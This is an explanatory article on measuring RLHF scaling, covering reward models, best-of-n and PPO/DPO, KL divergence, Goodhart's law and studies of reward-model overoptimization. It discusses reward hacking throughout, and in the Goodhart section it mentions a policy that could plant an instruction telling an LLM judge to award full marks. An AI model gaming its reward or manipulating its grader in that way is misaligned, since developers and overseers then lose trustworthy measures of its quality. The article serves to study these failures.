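# Measuring How Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Scales: Which Metrics, Benchmarks and Reward Proxies Can Be Trusted

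## What is measured when RLHF is scaled up

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. After its initial training on web text, a model only continues text, but developers want it to give answers that people find useful. Nobody can write a formula for usefulness, but people can say which of two answers they prefer, and RLHF turns those choices into a training signal. OpenAI's ChatGPT made the technique famous in late 2022, and it is now one of several training stages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it between instruction tuning, which teaches the question-and-answer format from examples, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where the training signal comes from checking answers to problems in areas such as mathematics.

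Scaling RLHF up means using more human comparisons, bigger models or longer optimization. Claims that this helps usually rest on a plot of some score against one of these inputs. Because human judgement is slow and expensive to collect, training uses a reward model that learns to imitate it, and often the same reward model, or a closely related one, also produces the score on the plot. A rising score can then mean either that the trained model has improved or that it is exploiting flaws in the reward model.

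### From comparisons to a trained policy

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI used to train InstructGPT. About 40 contractors wrote example answers, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on those answers. The contractors then ranked four to nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons.

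A reward model learns from those pairs. It is usually a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single number r, the score of an answer to a prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical formula for paired contests, links scores to choices:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

The difference between two scores is therefore the logarithm of the odds that a person picks the first answer. The probability of picking it is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when it leads by 1 and 88% when it leads by 2. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimizing the average of −log P over the pairs. Adding 5 to every score changes no prediction, so a raw reward of 3.2 can't be interpreted without knowing what the starting model scored.

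To test how well reward models predict human preferences, Ouyang and colleagues split their labelers into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. Ranking accuracy, the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the human choice higher, was 72.4% for labelers in the training groups and 69.6% for labelers in the group left out. Both figures are close to the rate at which the labelers agreed with one another, which was only about 73%.

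The last step pushes the policy, meaning the language model in training, towards answers that score higher. The crudest method changes no weights at all: best-of-n sampling draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning does change the weights, and its usual objective is

maximize: average reward − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy)

Here the KL divergence measures how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and a second network, the critic, predicts the score. Training makes answers more probable if they score above the prediction and less probable if they score below it. PPO clips each update to stop any one batch from moving the policy far.

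*DeepSeekMath* (Shao et al., 2024) introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which drops the critic. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt and uses their average score in place of the critic's forecast. If four answers score 3, 1, 1 and −1, the first gains probability, the last loses it, and the middle two get no push either way. This saves a lot of memory, because the critic is typically as big as the policy, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024).

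Direct preference optimization (DPO) does without a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began from the objective above. Its best possible policy has a known form: take the starting policy's probability for each answer, multiply by e^(r/β), and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that for the reward gives

r = β × log(policy probability / starting probability) + a term that depends only on the prompt

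Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so the last term cancels. Developers can then replace the scores with the log ratios and fit the policy directly to the comparisons. A DPO run still has a reward, but it is implicit in the policy. Lambert points out in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of the same textbook, that optimizing this reward too hard is still a risk.

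### Four things on the vertical axis

Proxy reward, the score that training or selection maximizes, is the easiest metric to plot because the training run already computes it. It is also almost guaranteed to rise, even when the answers don't improve. If a reward model assigns scores at random and is used for best-of-16 sampling, the selected answer will outscore a fresh answer from the same language model 16 times out of 17, because the fresh answer has only a 1-in-17 chance of scoring highest. The reward model would therefore report a 94% win rate with no improvement in quality. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that n/(n+1) is the highest win rate best-of-n can reach against the starting policy when the same reward is used for both selection and evaluation.

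A more demanding plot shows scores from a second scorer that stands in for the truth and supplied none of the training reward. In experiments, this may be a gold reward model, a fixed reward model whose scores the researchers treat as the truth. In everyday development, it is more often an LLM judge, a language model that grades or compares answers. The proxy's scores can rise while the second scorer's stay flat, because the proxy was trained on a limited set of comparisons and makes mistakes. Optimization favors answers with high proxy scores, and some of the highest go to answers the proxy overrates.

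An LLM judge stands in for human approval, but it is a model too, so its scores can diverge from what people prefer. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that reward models and automatic evaluation metrics do the same job, scoring text for quality, and that both are prone to spurious correlations. If a policy has drifted towards long, confident answers because the reward model overrates them, an LLM judge may overrate them too. Agreement between two judges is only weak evidence that they are right. Gehrmann had several LLMs decide whether the source article supported a summary. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict 89% of the time, yet the LLM judges matched the human label in only about 70 to 74% of cases. Some of that gap is noise in the labels, since the human annotators agreed with one another 73% of the time, less often than the two models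 did.

The measured gain also depends on who judges the outputs. Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers who were absent from the training data, and hired a second set of labelers who had produced none of that data. These labelers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the original ones. Without this check, the gain could have reflected only the preferences of the 40 contractors who labeled the training data.

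A fourth possible measure is checkable correctness, such as whether code passes its tests, a sum is right, or a cited page exists. People can approve of answers that fail these checks. In the Anthropic study *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers often preferred answers containing web addresses that did not work, even though they had been told that lying isn't helpful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) mentions an older case in which human feedback taught a robotic hand to look as if it had grasped a ball.

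Correctness alone is not enough to measure the effects of scaling RLHF, because most requests have no correct answer to check against. Open-ended generation and brainstorming made up about 57% of InstructGPT's prompts, compared with about 18% for classification and question answering. A model can also improve on tasks with checkable answers without people liking its responses any better.

### What goes on the horizontal axis

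The bottom of the plot varies just as much. The usual choices are:

- the number of comparisons behind the reward model
- the size of the reward model
- the size of the policy
- the number of samples per prompt, which is n in best-of-n and the group size in GRPO
- training compute, or a rough substitute such as training steps
- KL divergence from the starting policy

More comparisons or a larger reward model should make the reward proxy more accurate, while more best-of-n samples or training steps optimize harder against whatever proxy is used. RLHF could scale well in the first way but not the second, so a single curve isn't enough to judge both.

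KL divergence differs from the rest of the list in that nobody buys it directly. It is a reading of how far optimization has carried the policy:

KL = the average, over answers from the trained policy, of log(trained probability / starting probability)

KL divergence is measured in nats when it is calculated with natural logarithms. A divergence of 2 nats means that the trained policy's answers are, on a geometric average, about e², or 7.4, times as probable under the trained policy as under the initial one.

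For best-of-n there is a formula that needs no measurement:

KL = log n − (n−1)/n

The formula for the KL divergence between best-of-n sampling and the original policy, log n − (n−1)/n, comes from ranking all possible answers from 0 to 1 by reward. A random answer is equally likely to land anywhere on that scale, while the best of n has probability density n·u^(n−1) at rank u. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density over the winning answers. For n = 16, it is 2.7726 − 0.9375, or about 1.84 nats. The number of samples needed rises quickly, since 1,000 samples reach only 5.9 nats and 10 nats take about 60,000.

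Beirami and colleagues showed that this formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound. In their toy example, a model has two possible outputs, each with probability one half. Best-of-n can at most make the better one certain, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, but the formula gives 1.84 nats at n = 16 and keeps growing with n. The formula is close when the model is unlikely to produce the same answer twice, as with long free-form text, but it can be badly off for one-word answers.

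KL is a sensible axis for following one method through a run, but comparing PPO and best-of-n at equal KL is not a sensible way to decide which is better. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL than best-of-n to get the same amount of optimization. A policy can drift in ways unrelated to the reward, which raises KL without raising any score, while a tiny, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a lot and add very little KL.

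### Win rates and Elo scores

Studies normally report human approval, and the verdicts of LLM judges that compare answers, as a win rate, which is the share of paired comparisons in which one model's answer beats another's. The win rate depends on the opponent. Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85% of comparisons, but they preferred the same model in only 71% once GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt.

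Elo scores, which come from chess, put many models on one scale. *Elo Uncovered* (2023) gives the conversion for models A and B with ratings R_A and R_B:

expected win rate of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win rate w corresponds to an Elo rating gap of 400 × log₁₀(w/(1−w)). A gap of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% win rate. InstructGPT's win rates of 85% and 71% correspond to gaps of about 301 and 156 points.

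Elo scores use the Bradley-Terry model with different units, so a difference of one unit in reward score corresponds to about 174 Elo points. Bai and colleagues used this conversion to predict people's preferences from reward scores, but in their own runs the crowdworkers' Elo scores did not match the predictions.

Average score and win rate can rank two models differently even when Bradley-Terry holds perfectly. An example in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) has three possible answers with scores of 0, 0.69 and 2.20. Suppose one policy always gives the middle answer, for an average of 0.69. Another gives the best answer a third of the time and the worst one otherwise, for an average of 0.73. The second policy has the higher average because the best answer scores so high, but it loses slightly more than half of its contests with the first. Reporting an increase in reward is therefore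 a different claim from reporting an increase in win rate.

### Goodhart's law

In the 1970s, the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities in monetary policy tend to collapse once people use them for control. The popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this happens, and all four have RLHF versions.

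Regressional Goodhart occurs when the proxy equals true quality plus noise, because selecting for a high proxy score also selects for noise. The top-scoring answer out of 16 is probably good, but with a score inflated by noise. Gao and colleagues analyzed the simple case in which quality and noise are independent and both follow a bell curve. The real share of any gain in proxy reward is then the variance of quality divided by the combined variance of quality and noise. If the two variances are equal, half the gain is real. True quality still rises whenever the proxy does, so this mechanism alone cannot explain a decline in quality.

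In extremal Goodhart, the proxy is right in the range where it learned and wrong beyond it. For example, longer answers may really have been better among the comparisons that people judged, and the reward model may have learned to favor length without limit. Optimization then pushes answers past the lengths in the data until they ramble. Gao and colleagues saw policies produce very long answers where a short one was preferable.

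In the causal form, the proxy correlates with quality but does not cause it. Informative answers tend to be long because information takes up room, but padding an answer makes it longer without adding information. Padding therefore doesn't improve answers, even though length and quality were correlated at every length in the data.

The adversarial form of Goodhart's law would occur in RLHF if a policy with aims of its own actively manipulated its grader, for instance by including in its answer an instruction to an LLM judge to award full marks. Gao and colleagues thought their 2022 models were too weak for such strategies and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models were capable of them. This warning applies more strongly to the much more capable models of 2026.

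Whether excess optimization only wastes effort or does damage depends in part on how often the proxy is wildly wrong. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) call the first case weak and the second strong. They proved that the difference depends on the tail of the gap between proxy and goal. Long tails, where huge errors are not vanishingly rare, favour a Goodhart effect. Ranking accuracy is a poor guide to this risk because a score such as 72% is an average over ordinary pairs of answers and gives almost no information about the rare, enormous errors that a strong optimizer is likely to find.

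### Overoptimization and overfitting

Overoptimization is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while true quality falls. It is easy to confuse with overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples, so that a measure such as accuracy improves on those examples but worsens on new ones. Lambert distinguishes the two by noting that an overoptimized policy gets better at earning the proxy reward even on fresh prompts, but the proxy no longer tracks what people wanted. Gao and colleagues count overfitting as a special case of Goodhart's law, with the score on a finite sample as the proxy, so the distinction depends partly on how the terms are defined.

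InstructGPT shows how different overfitting and overoptimization can look. In the first stage of training, when the model learned to copy human-written answers, its loss on held-back examples got worse after one pass through the data, which is the usual sign of overfitting. Ouyang and colleagues still trained for 16 passes because the extra training improved both the reward model's scores and the human ratings. Overoptimization shows the opposite pattern. Scores on new prompts stay good as long as the same reward model assigns them, so detecting the problem requires a different judge.

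## Overoptimization measured with a reward model in place of people

People are the obvious choice for that different judge, but their ratings are expensive. Neighboring points on a training curve differ only slightly, so each point needs many ratings, and fitting a formula takes many points. In their 2022 study, Gao and colleagues avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of people. Later measurements of overoptimization often start from this design and the two formulas it produced.

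### A reward model as ground truth

The gold reward model was the 6-billion-parameter (6B) reward model from InstructGPT. A GPT-3 policy generated pairs of answers to instructions, and the answer with the higher gold score counted as the better one. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 synthetic comparisons this way, kept 10% for validation, and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimized a policy, usually of 1.2B parameters, against these proxies, using either PPO or best-of-n sampling with n up to 60,000. They recorded both the proxy score, which the policy was optimized to increase, and the gold score, which was not used in the optimization. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of one.

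The gold score for a single prompt can rise and fall erratically as more answers are sampled, and the smooth curves appear only in averages over many prompts. One prompt in the experiment was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Among 10 answers, the one that a small 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it was a muddled answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Among 30,000, it was a pothole, with a proxy score of 0.95 and a gold score of 0.55.

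### Two formulas for the gold score

On average, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance (for small changes, moving the policy twice as far costs about four times the KL), so Gao and colleagues took its square root, d = √KL, as their measure of how far the policy had moved. Two formulas fitted the gold score R:

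best-of-n: R = d(a − b·d)

reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

In both, a sets how much early optimization gains and b sets how fast that gain erodes. Their values differ between the two methods and across proxies.

For best-of-n, the slope of the curve is a − 2bd. It reaches zero at d = a/(2b), where the gold score peaks at a²/(4b). The gain falls to zero at d = a/b, which is twice the distance and four times the KL of the peak. For example, if a = 1 and b = 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, or 4 nats, which best-of-n reaches with about 147 samples. By 60,000 samples the gain has shrunk to 0.66. It reaches zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million samples, so a project using best-of-n would probably exhaust its budget before losing the whole gain.

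For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, which is zero at d = e^(a/b − 1). The gain peaks there at b·e^(a/b − 1) and falls to zero at d = e^(a/b), which is about 2.7 times the d and 7.4 times the KL of the peak. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 at 7.4 nats and is zero at 55 nats. The formula can't be right near the start of training, because its slope is infinite at d = 0. Gao and colleagues tried formulas with a finite slope there, such as one that replaces log d with log(1 + d), but these extrapolated worse or needed an extra parameter.

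Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to 1,000 samples. When they later extended the experiment to 60,000, the new gold scores followed the curve, which is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data. They also tested the reinforcement learning formula by fitting it to low KL values and extrapolating, but this test was weaker because they had already seen the higher-KL data when they chose the formula's form.

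Larger proxies gave better curves. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a hardly changed and b fell. Training on more comparisons also helped, though less regularly, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size barely beat random guessing. New data helped more than extra passes over the same data. A proxy that guesses at random has a loss of 0.693. One pass over 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686, four passes over the same comparisons to 0.684, and one pass over 8,000 different comparisons to 0.655.

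The formula also gives a rough estimate of the gain from collecting fresh comparisons during training, as many projects do. Suppose the policy covers the distance d in k equal stretches, with a new reward model for each. Each stretch gains (d/k)(a − b·log(d/k)), so the total gain is d(a − b·log d + b·log k), which is b·d·log k more than a single run gains. In the example with a peak gain of 1.36, four rounds would add 1.88. This assumes that a and b stay the same from round to round and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues left both assumptions for others to test.

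### Noise alone does not bend the curve

In regressional Goodhart, the simplest account of a flawed proxy, a short calculation gives the share of a proxy gain that is real. Call the true reward X and the noise Z, let them be independent bell curves centered on zero with variances σ² and τ², and let the proxy score be S = X + Z. With bell curves, the best estimate of X from S is a straight line whose slope is the covariance of X and S divided by the variance of S. The noise is independent of X, so the covariance is just σ², and

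average true reward at proxy score s = s × σ²/(σ² + τ²)

With both variances at 1, the winner among 16 samples has an average proxy score of 2.50 and an average true reward of half that, 1.25. Among 1,000 samples, the averages are 4.58 and 2.29. The slope is positive however large the noise is, but the gold scores fell, so real proxies must err in some other way. Gao and colleagues think the main cause is extremal Goodhart, in which answers move outside the range of the proxy's training data. They attribute most of the b term to this and part of the a term to noise.

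Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) later proved in *Whether or Where?* that the effect of best-of-n depends on the shape of the noise, assuming that true quality has a limited range and the noise added to it is independent. With bell-curve noise, quality never falls as n grows. With Laplace noise, which has somewhat fatter tails, quality levels off. With heavy-tailed noise, where huge errors are not very rare, it eventually returns to the average of an answer picked at random. If the noise is instead larger on bad answers than on good ones, even bell-curve noise can make best-of-n worse than random choice, because the highest scores then come from bad answers with lucky errors.

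*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives a formula for roughly where the turn comes. Let correct answers have an average score m₁ and a spread (standard deviation) s₁, and let wrong answers have a lower average m₂ and a larger spread s₂. The top score among n draws from a bell curve is about the average plus the spread times √(2 log n), so the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

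n = exp((m₁ − m₂)² / (2(s₂ − s₁)²))

Suppose correct answers score 1 point higher than wrong ones on average, with a spread of 1. The crossover comes at around 3,000 samples if the wrong answers have a spread of 1.25, but at around 7 if their spread is 1.5. The proxy's accuracy at ranking a correct answer above a wrong one is almost the same in both cases, at 73% and 71%, so a team that looked only at accuracy could not tell which case it had.

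In some settings, a decline seems to be rare. Gui and colleagues looked for downturns in existing pools of 32 answers per prompt on tasks with checkable results, using many combinations of task and reward model. They found few failures linked to the top of the score range, all of them in code generation. In a separate test with 256 answers per math problem, none of the reward models showed a statistically supported downturn in the normal format. One did when it scored the answer without the question. Its accuracy peaked at 4 samples instead of 64 and had dropped by 6 percentage points at 256. These results cover only modest values of n, and errors in the top 0.1% of scores that hardly affect a choice among 32 answers can decide a choice among 10,000.

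### What KL divergence can measure

PPO and best-of-n can reach the same KL with different amounts of optimization, which Gao and colleagues attribute to how each method searches. Best-of-n stays close to the starting policy, and its KL grows only with log n. Each PPO step starts from the policy the previous step produced, and without a KL penalty the KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. The two methods looked much more alike when Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score rather than against KL, though PPO started with a wider gap between the two scores and reached a higher peak gold score.

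The best-of-n values have a smaller problem, because the usual formula gives only an upper bound on the true KL. Beirami and colleagues also proved that the formula overstates the true KL by at most 2n(n−1)δ, where δ is the probability of the policy's most likely answer. At 60,000 samples, this guarantees an error below a tenth of a nat only if no answer is more likely than about one in 70 billion, and a short answer such as "A sponge" is surely more likely than that.

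Many projects use a KL penalty to prevent overoptimization. In Gao and colleagues' runs, the penalty only made training converge sooner, much like early stopping. A penalized policy got a higher proxy score than an unpenalized one at the same KL, but its gold score was no better. A team that tracked only the proxy score would have wrongly concluded that the penalty helped. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be especially sensitive to training settings, and they set the penalty to zero in all their other reinforcement learning runs.

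In theory, a cap on KL protects against bad errors in the proxy only under certain conditions. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that if the proxy's errors have heavy tails, a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy reward at almost no KL while being no more useful than the model it started from. It does this by giving answers with enormous proxy errors slightly more often, which barely changes the policy as a whole. If the errors have light tails and are independent of true usefulness, and usefulness has no upper limit, relaxing the KL penalty lets the policy's usefulness grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found score distributions mostly consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require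 over 13 nats of KL, and doing so would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. This kind of failure was therefore unlikely for those models, but Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption probably fails in practice.

Gao and colleagues found no satisfactory formula for the proxy scores. The scores seemed to rise in a straight line with d, but a straight line fitted poorly, and the forms that worked for gold scores gave values that were too low when extrapolated. This matters because a real project has only the proxy curve, and the regularities that Gao and colleagues found are in the gold curve.

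### Direct alignment and the size of the policy

DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it shows the same pattern of overoptimization. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B parameters to summarize Reddit posts with DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven strengths of the KL constraint. Instead of a gold score, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. As the constraint loosened, this win rate rose and then fell. Runs with looser constraints often peaked after only a quarter of the training data.

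The 2022 reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. But a quadratic curve in d, which is essentially the best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The evidence that quality rises and then falls is much stronger than the evidence for either curve.

Studies disagree about whether larger policies overoptimize more. Gao and colleagues trained policies of 1.2B and 6B parameters against the same proxy. The larger policy started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They had expected the larger policy to exploit the proxy faster, though they tried only two sizes. Rafailov and colleagues found that a 1B model overoptimized almost at once and that a 6.9B model was less prone to it. In the methods they studied,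 the policy also serves as the reward model, so a larger policy comes with a larger reward model. Larger reward models had also helped in Gao and colleagues' experiment.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) points the other way. The paper trained policies to write stories, using LLM judges to choose between pairs of each policy's own drafts. A larger 32B judge served as the gold evaluator. When the 4B judge in training reasoned before giving its verdict, the 8B policy's gold rating peaked at around step 130 of about 460, the 4B policy's at around step 320, and those of the two smaller policies near the end. When the judge gave only a verdict, larger policies simply reached higher gold ratings. These peaks are measured in training steps and those of Gao and colleagues in KL, so the two findings may be compatible, but they don't establish a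 general rule about policy size.

### How far a given number of comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues could describe the effect of the proxy's size neatly, but not the effect of the amount of comparison data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took up that gap in September 2026. They asked how much gold reward any policy could gain from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, and arrived at

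largest gain ≈ constant × √(min(log M, K))

The gain therefore stops growing when either the data or the KL budget runs out. Their model is deliberately simple. Every possible answer has a true reward drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and each prompt makes a random fraction p of the answers suitable. Somebody who doesn't know the rewards chooses M pairs of answers to compare. The policy then selects an answer based on the results.

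The KL limit reflects how rare high rewards are. The highest of N draws from a bell curve is on average about σ√(2 log N) above the mean. A policy limited to K nats can concentrate its choices about as much as picking the best of e^K draws would, which gives a gain of about σ√(2K). The proof shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2 for every positive t. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). Since d = √K, this matches the early part of the best-of-n formula, where the gain is roughly proportional to d.

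The data limit exists because the comparisons cover few answers. M pairs involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so the policy's expected quality on those others is only average. About 2pM of the compared answers suit a given prompt. Even a policy that always picked the best of them could gain no more than about the highest of 2pM draws, or σ√(2 log(2pM)). Aouad and colleagues constructed a set of comparisons and a policy that come within a constant factor of these limits, so the bound can't be improved much. The bound also holds for noisy comparisons.

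√(log M) grows very slowly with the number of comparisons M. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, 500 times the data, raises it by 40%, from 2.53 to 3.55. In practice, the KL budget should grow like log(pM), because a smaller budget wastes data and a larger one brings no further improvement.

However, the theory predicts a ceiling but no decline. To show that the limit can be reached, Aouad and colleagues use a proxy that equals the average true reward given the comparisons, which is the best possible estimate. A policy's expected proxy reward then always equals its expected true reward, so overoptimization can't happen. Their experiments include real reward models with misleading scores, but the theory doesn't explain how fast quality falls once a policy passes the peak.

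Those experiments used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold reward model and proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts, a 4B model wrote 600 answers, which made 300 pairs. The training sets ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested on 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts. They optimized against the proxy without training a policy, using best-of-n and also reweighting the answers by e^(β × proxy score), which imitates ideal reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. For each amount of data, they took the highest gold gain at any setting, and they then fitted curves to ten such peaks.

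The square root of log M fitted very well. For the 0.6B proxy with best-of-n it explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M itself. These comparisons clearly rule out steady growth with the amount of data. Plain log M is a much closer competitor, as these examples of the fits show:

| Proxy and labels | Optimization | Fit of √(log M), R² | Fit of log M, R² | p-value of the difference |
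|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, clean | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| 0.6B, clean | reweighting | 0.991 | 0.988 | 1.000 |
| 0.6B, noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.392 |
| 0.6B, noisy | reweighting | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.708 |
| 1.7B, noisy | reweighting | 0.953 | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| 4B, clean | reweighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.002 |

For the 0.6B proxy, the fits of √(log M) and log M are statistically indistinguishable. With noisy labels, where random draws reversed 33.6% of the clean preferences, log M fits slightly better. √(log M) fits significantly better only for the two larger proxies with clean labels. The curves are hard to tell apart partly because, over this range of M, a straight line in log M never differs from √(log M) by more than about 4% of the total rise. The difference would matter for a much bigger project, since another thousandfold increase in data would add 0.85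 times the earlier rise under √(log M) and 1.11 times under log M.

The experiment also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons each, from 2 prompts in the smallest training set to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the benefit may therefore come from the variety of prompts rather than the number of comparisons. People planning human annotation often have to choose between more prompts and more comparisons per prompt, and the fitted curve can't help them decide.

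The way the experiment located the peak is a harder problem for anyone who wants to use the result. Aouad and colleagues chose the n with the highest gold reward, on the same prompts they used to measure the gain. A real project has no gold reward. If it chose n by proxy score, it would always take the largest value available, and its gain could be well below the fitted curve, which shows what is achievable with perfect knowledge of when to stop. To find the stopping point, a project would need human ratings at several values of n.

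### What the gold reward model leaves out

A gold reward model makes the true score easy to obtain because its output is defined as the true score. Gao and colleagues acknowledge the main limitation: their experiments capture the mismatch between the proxy and the labels, but not the mismatch between the labels and what people want. In real RLHF, both contribute to overoptimization. Labelers can choose an answer that only appears to be what they are looking for, and a policy can learn to produce such answers. The riddle about the holes shows how large this second mismatch can be. The gold model scored the pothole 0.55 and the sponge 0.48, so the experiment would count a policy that switched from the sponge to the pothole as having improved.

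Errors that the proxy and the gold model share can't be detected, for a similar reason. In the 2022 experiment both had the GPT-3 architecture, and the proxy learned from the gold model's labels, so it could inherit the gold model's mistakes. Gao and colleagues warn that correlation between reward models might keep their results from carrying over to the real world. Afrin and Shihab proved in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) that adding more reward models doesn't reveal a shared error. Each model's score is true quality plus an error. If an answer's quality were higher by some amount and every model's error were lower by the same amount, all the scores would be the same. Only an outside measure of quality can distinguish the two cases.

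Averaging doesn't remove such errors either. If J models have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, averaging them helps as much as averaging J/(1 + (J−1)ρ) independent models. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging ten models helps less than averaging two independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are more strongly correlated between accurate models and between models from the same developer or with the same architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Replacing a 6B gold model with a 70B one may therefore bring the scores closer to human judgement on ordinary answers but still leave the proxy and the gold model wrong about the same unusual ones.

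The story-writing experiment hints that results can depend heavily on the choice of gold model. Raychev and colleagues took their gold evaluator, training judges and policies all from the Qwen3 family. The gold evaluator rated policies trained with verdict-only judges above those trained with reasoning judges by 135 and 269 Elo points in two of the settings, which correspond to win rates of about 69% and 82%. When a different judge compared the two kinds of policy in the same settings, those trained with verdict-only judges won 17 of 40 and 25 of 40 comparisons, a combined rate of 52.5% (95% interval 42% to 63%). This second judge was also a Qwen3 model and used a different rubric, so its results don't settle which policies write better stories. But the large advantage found by the gold evaluator did not reappear, even with a judge from the same model family.

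The experiment also doesn't include policies that can manipulate their grader, the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Gao and colleagues suggest that such manipulation could come with abrupt changes that break the trends. Extrapolating a smooth curve fitted at low KL would then give no warning of these changes. If the same manipulation also worked on the gold model, both scores would rise together, just as they would in this design if the policy had improved.

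## Overoptimization measured with people and with held-out reward models

A gold reward model can't expose errors that it shares with the proxy, but human raters can expose at least some of them. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize with human feedback* reported a test with human raters in 2020, two years before Gao and colleagues replaced the raters with a model. In 2022 Bai and colleagues also collected human ratings during training, and they tried a cheaper check that used a second reward model. The language models in both experiments were far weaker than today's, but the results are still useful evidence about the shape of the curve and about what each kind of check can detect.

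### Summaries rated by people

The 2020 experiment trained models to summarize Reddit posts. About 80 contractors compared pairs of summaries, and a reward model learned from their choices. PPO then trained policies, mainly with 1.3B and 6.7B parameters, to write summaries that the reward model scored highly.

To test how far summaries could be optimized against the reward model, OpenAI trained policies with different KL penalties and had labelers judge the summaries from each. The best summaries had roughly the same predicted reward as the 99th percentile of the human-written summaries in the dataset. Beyond that, more optimization eventually made the summaries worse, even though the reward model predicted that people would like them more. In one post, a 28-year-old wondered whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. An overoptimized summary of it began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees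 start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons" and ended in swearing.

Only 1% of human-written summaries score above the 99th percentile, so the reward model was probably trained on few examples like the ones a policy writes at that level. This fits the extremal form of Goodhart's law. It also suggests a simple way to watch for overoptimization, which is to check where a policy's average score falls among the scores of ordinary human answers. The 99% figure comes from one task and one reward model, so overoptimization could set in at a quite different point elsewhere.

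The human ratings were also biased, because labelers tended to prefer longer summaries and the policies learned to write the longest ones allowed. Labelers preferred the 6.7B model's summaries to the human-written ones 70% of the time, or 65% after OpenAI controlled for length, so length accounted for about a quarter of the model's lead over an even split. Whether that quarter is a real improvement depends on whether readers want coverage or brevity. The judges also came from the same OpenAI workforce whose choices had trained the reward model. Their ratings could show where the reward model mispredicted their preferences, but not whether other readers shared those preferences.

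Human ratings are also noisy. With 500 comparisons per policy, for example, a win rate near 50% has a 95% margin of error of about 4 percentage points. That is precise enough to detect a large decline but not to determine the exact form of the curve.

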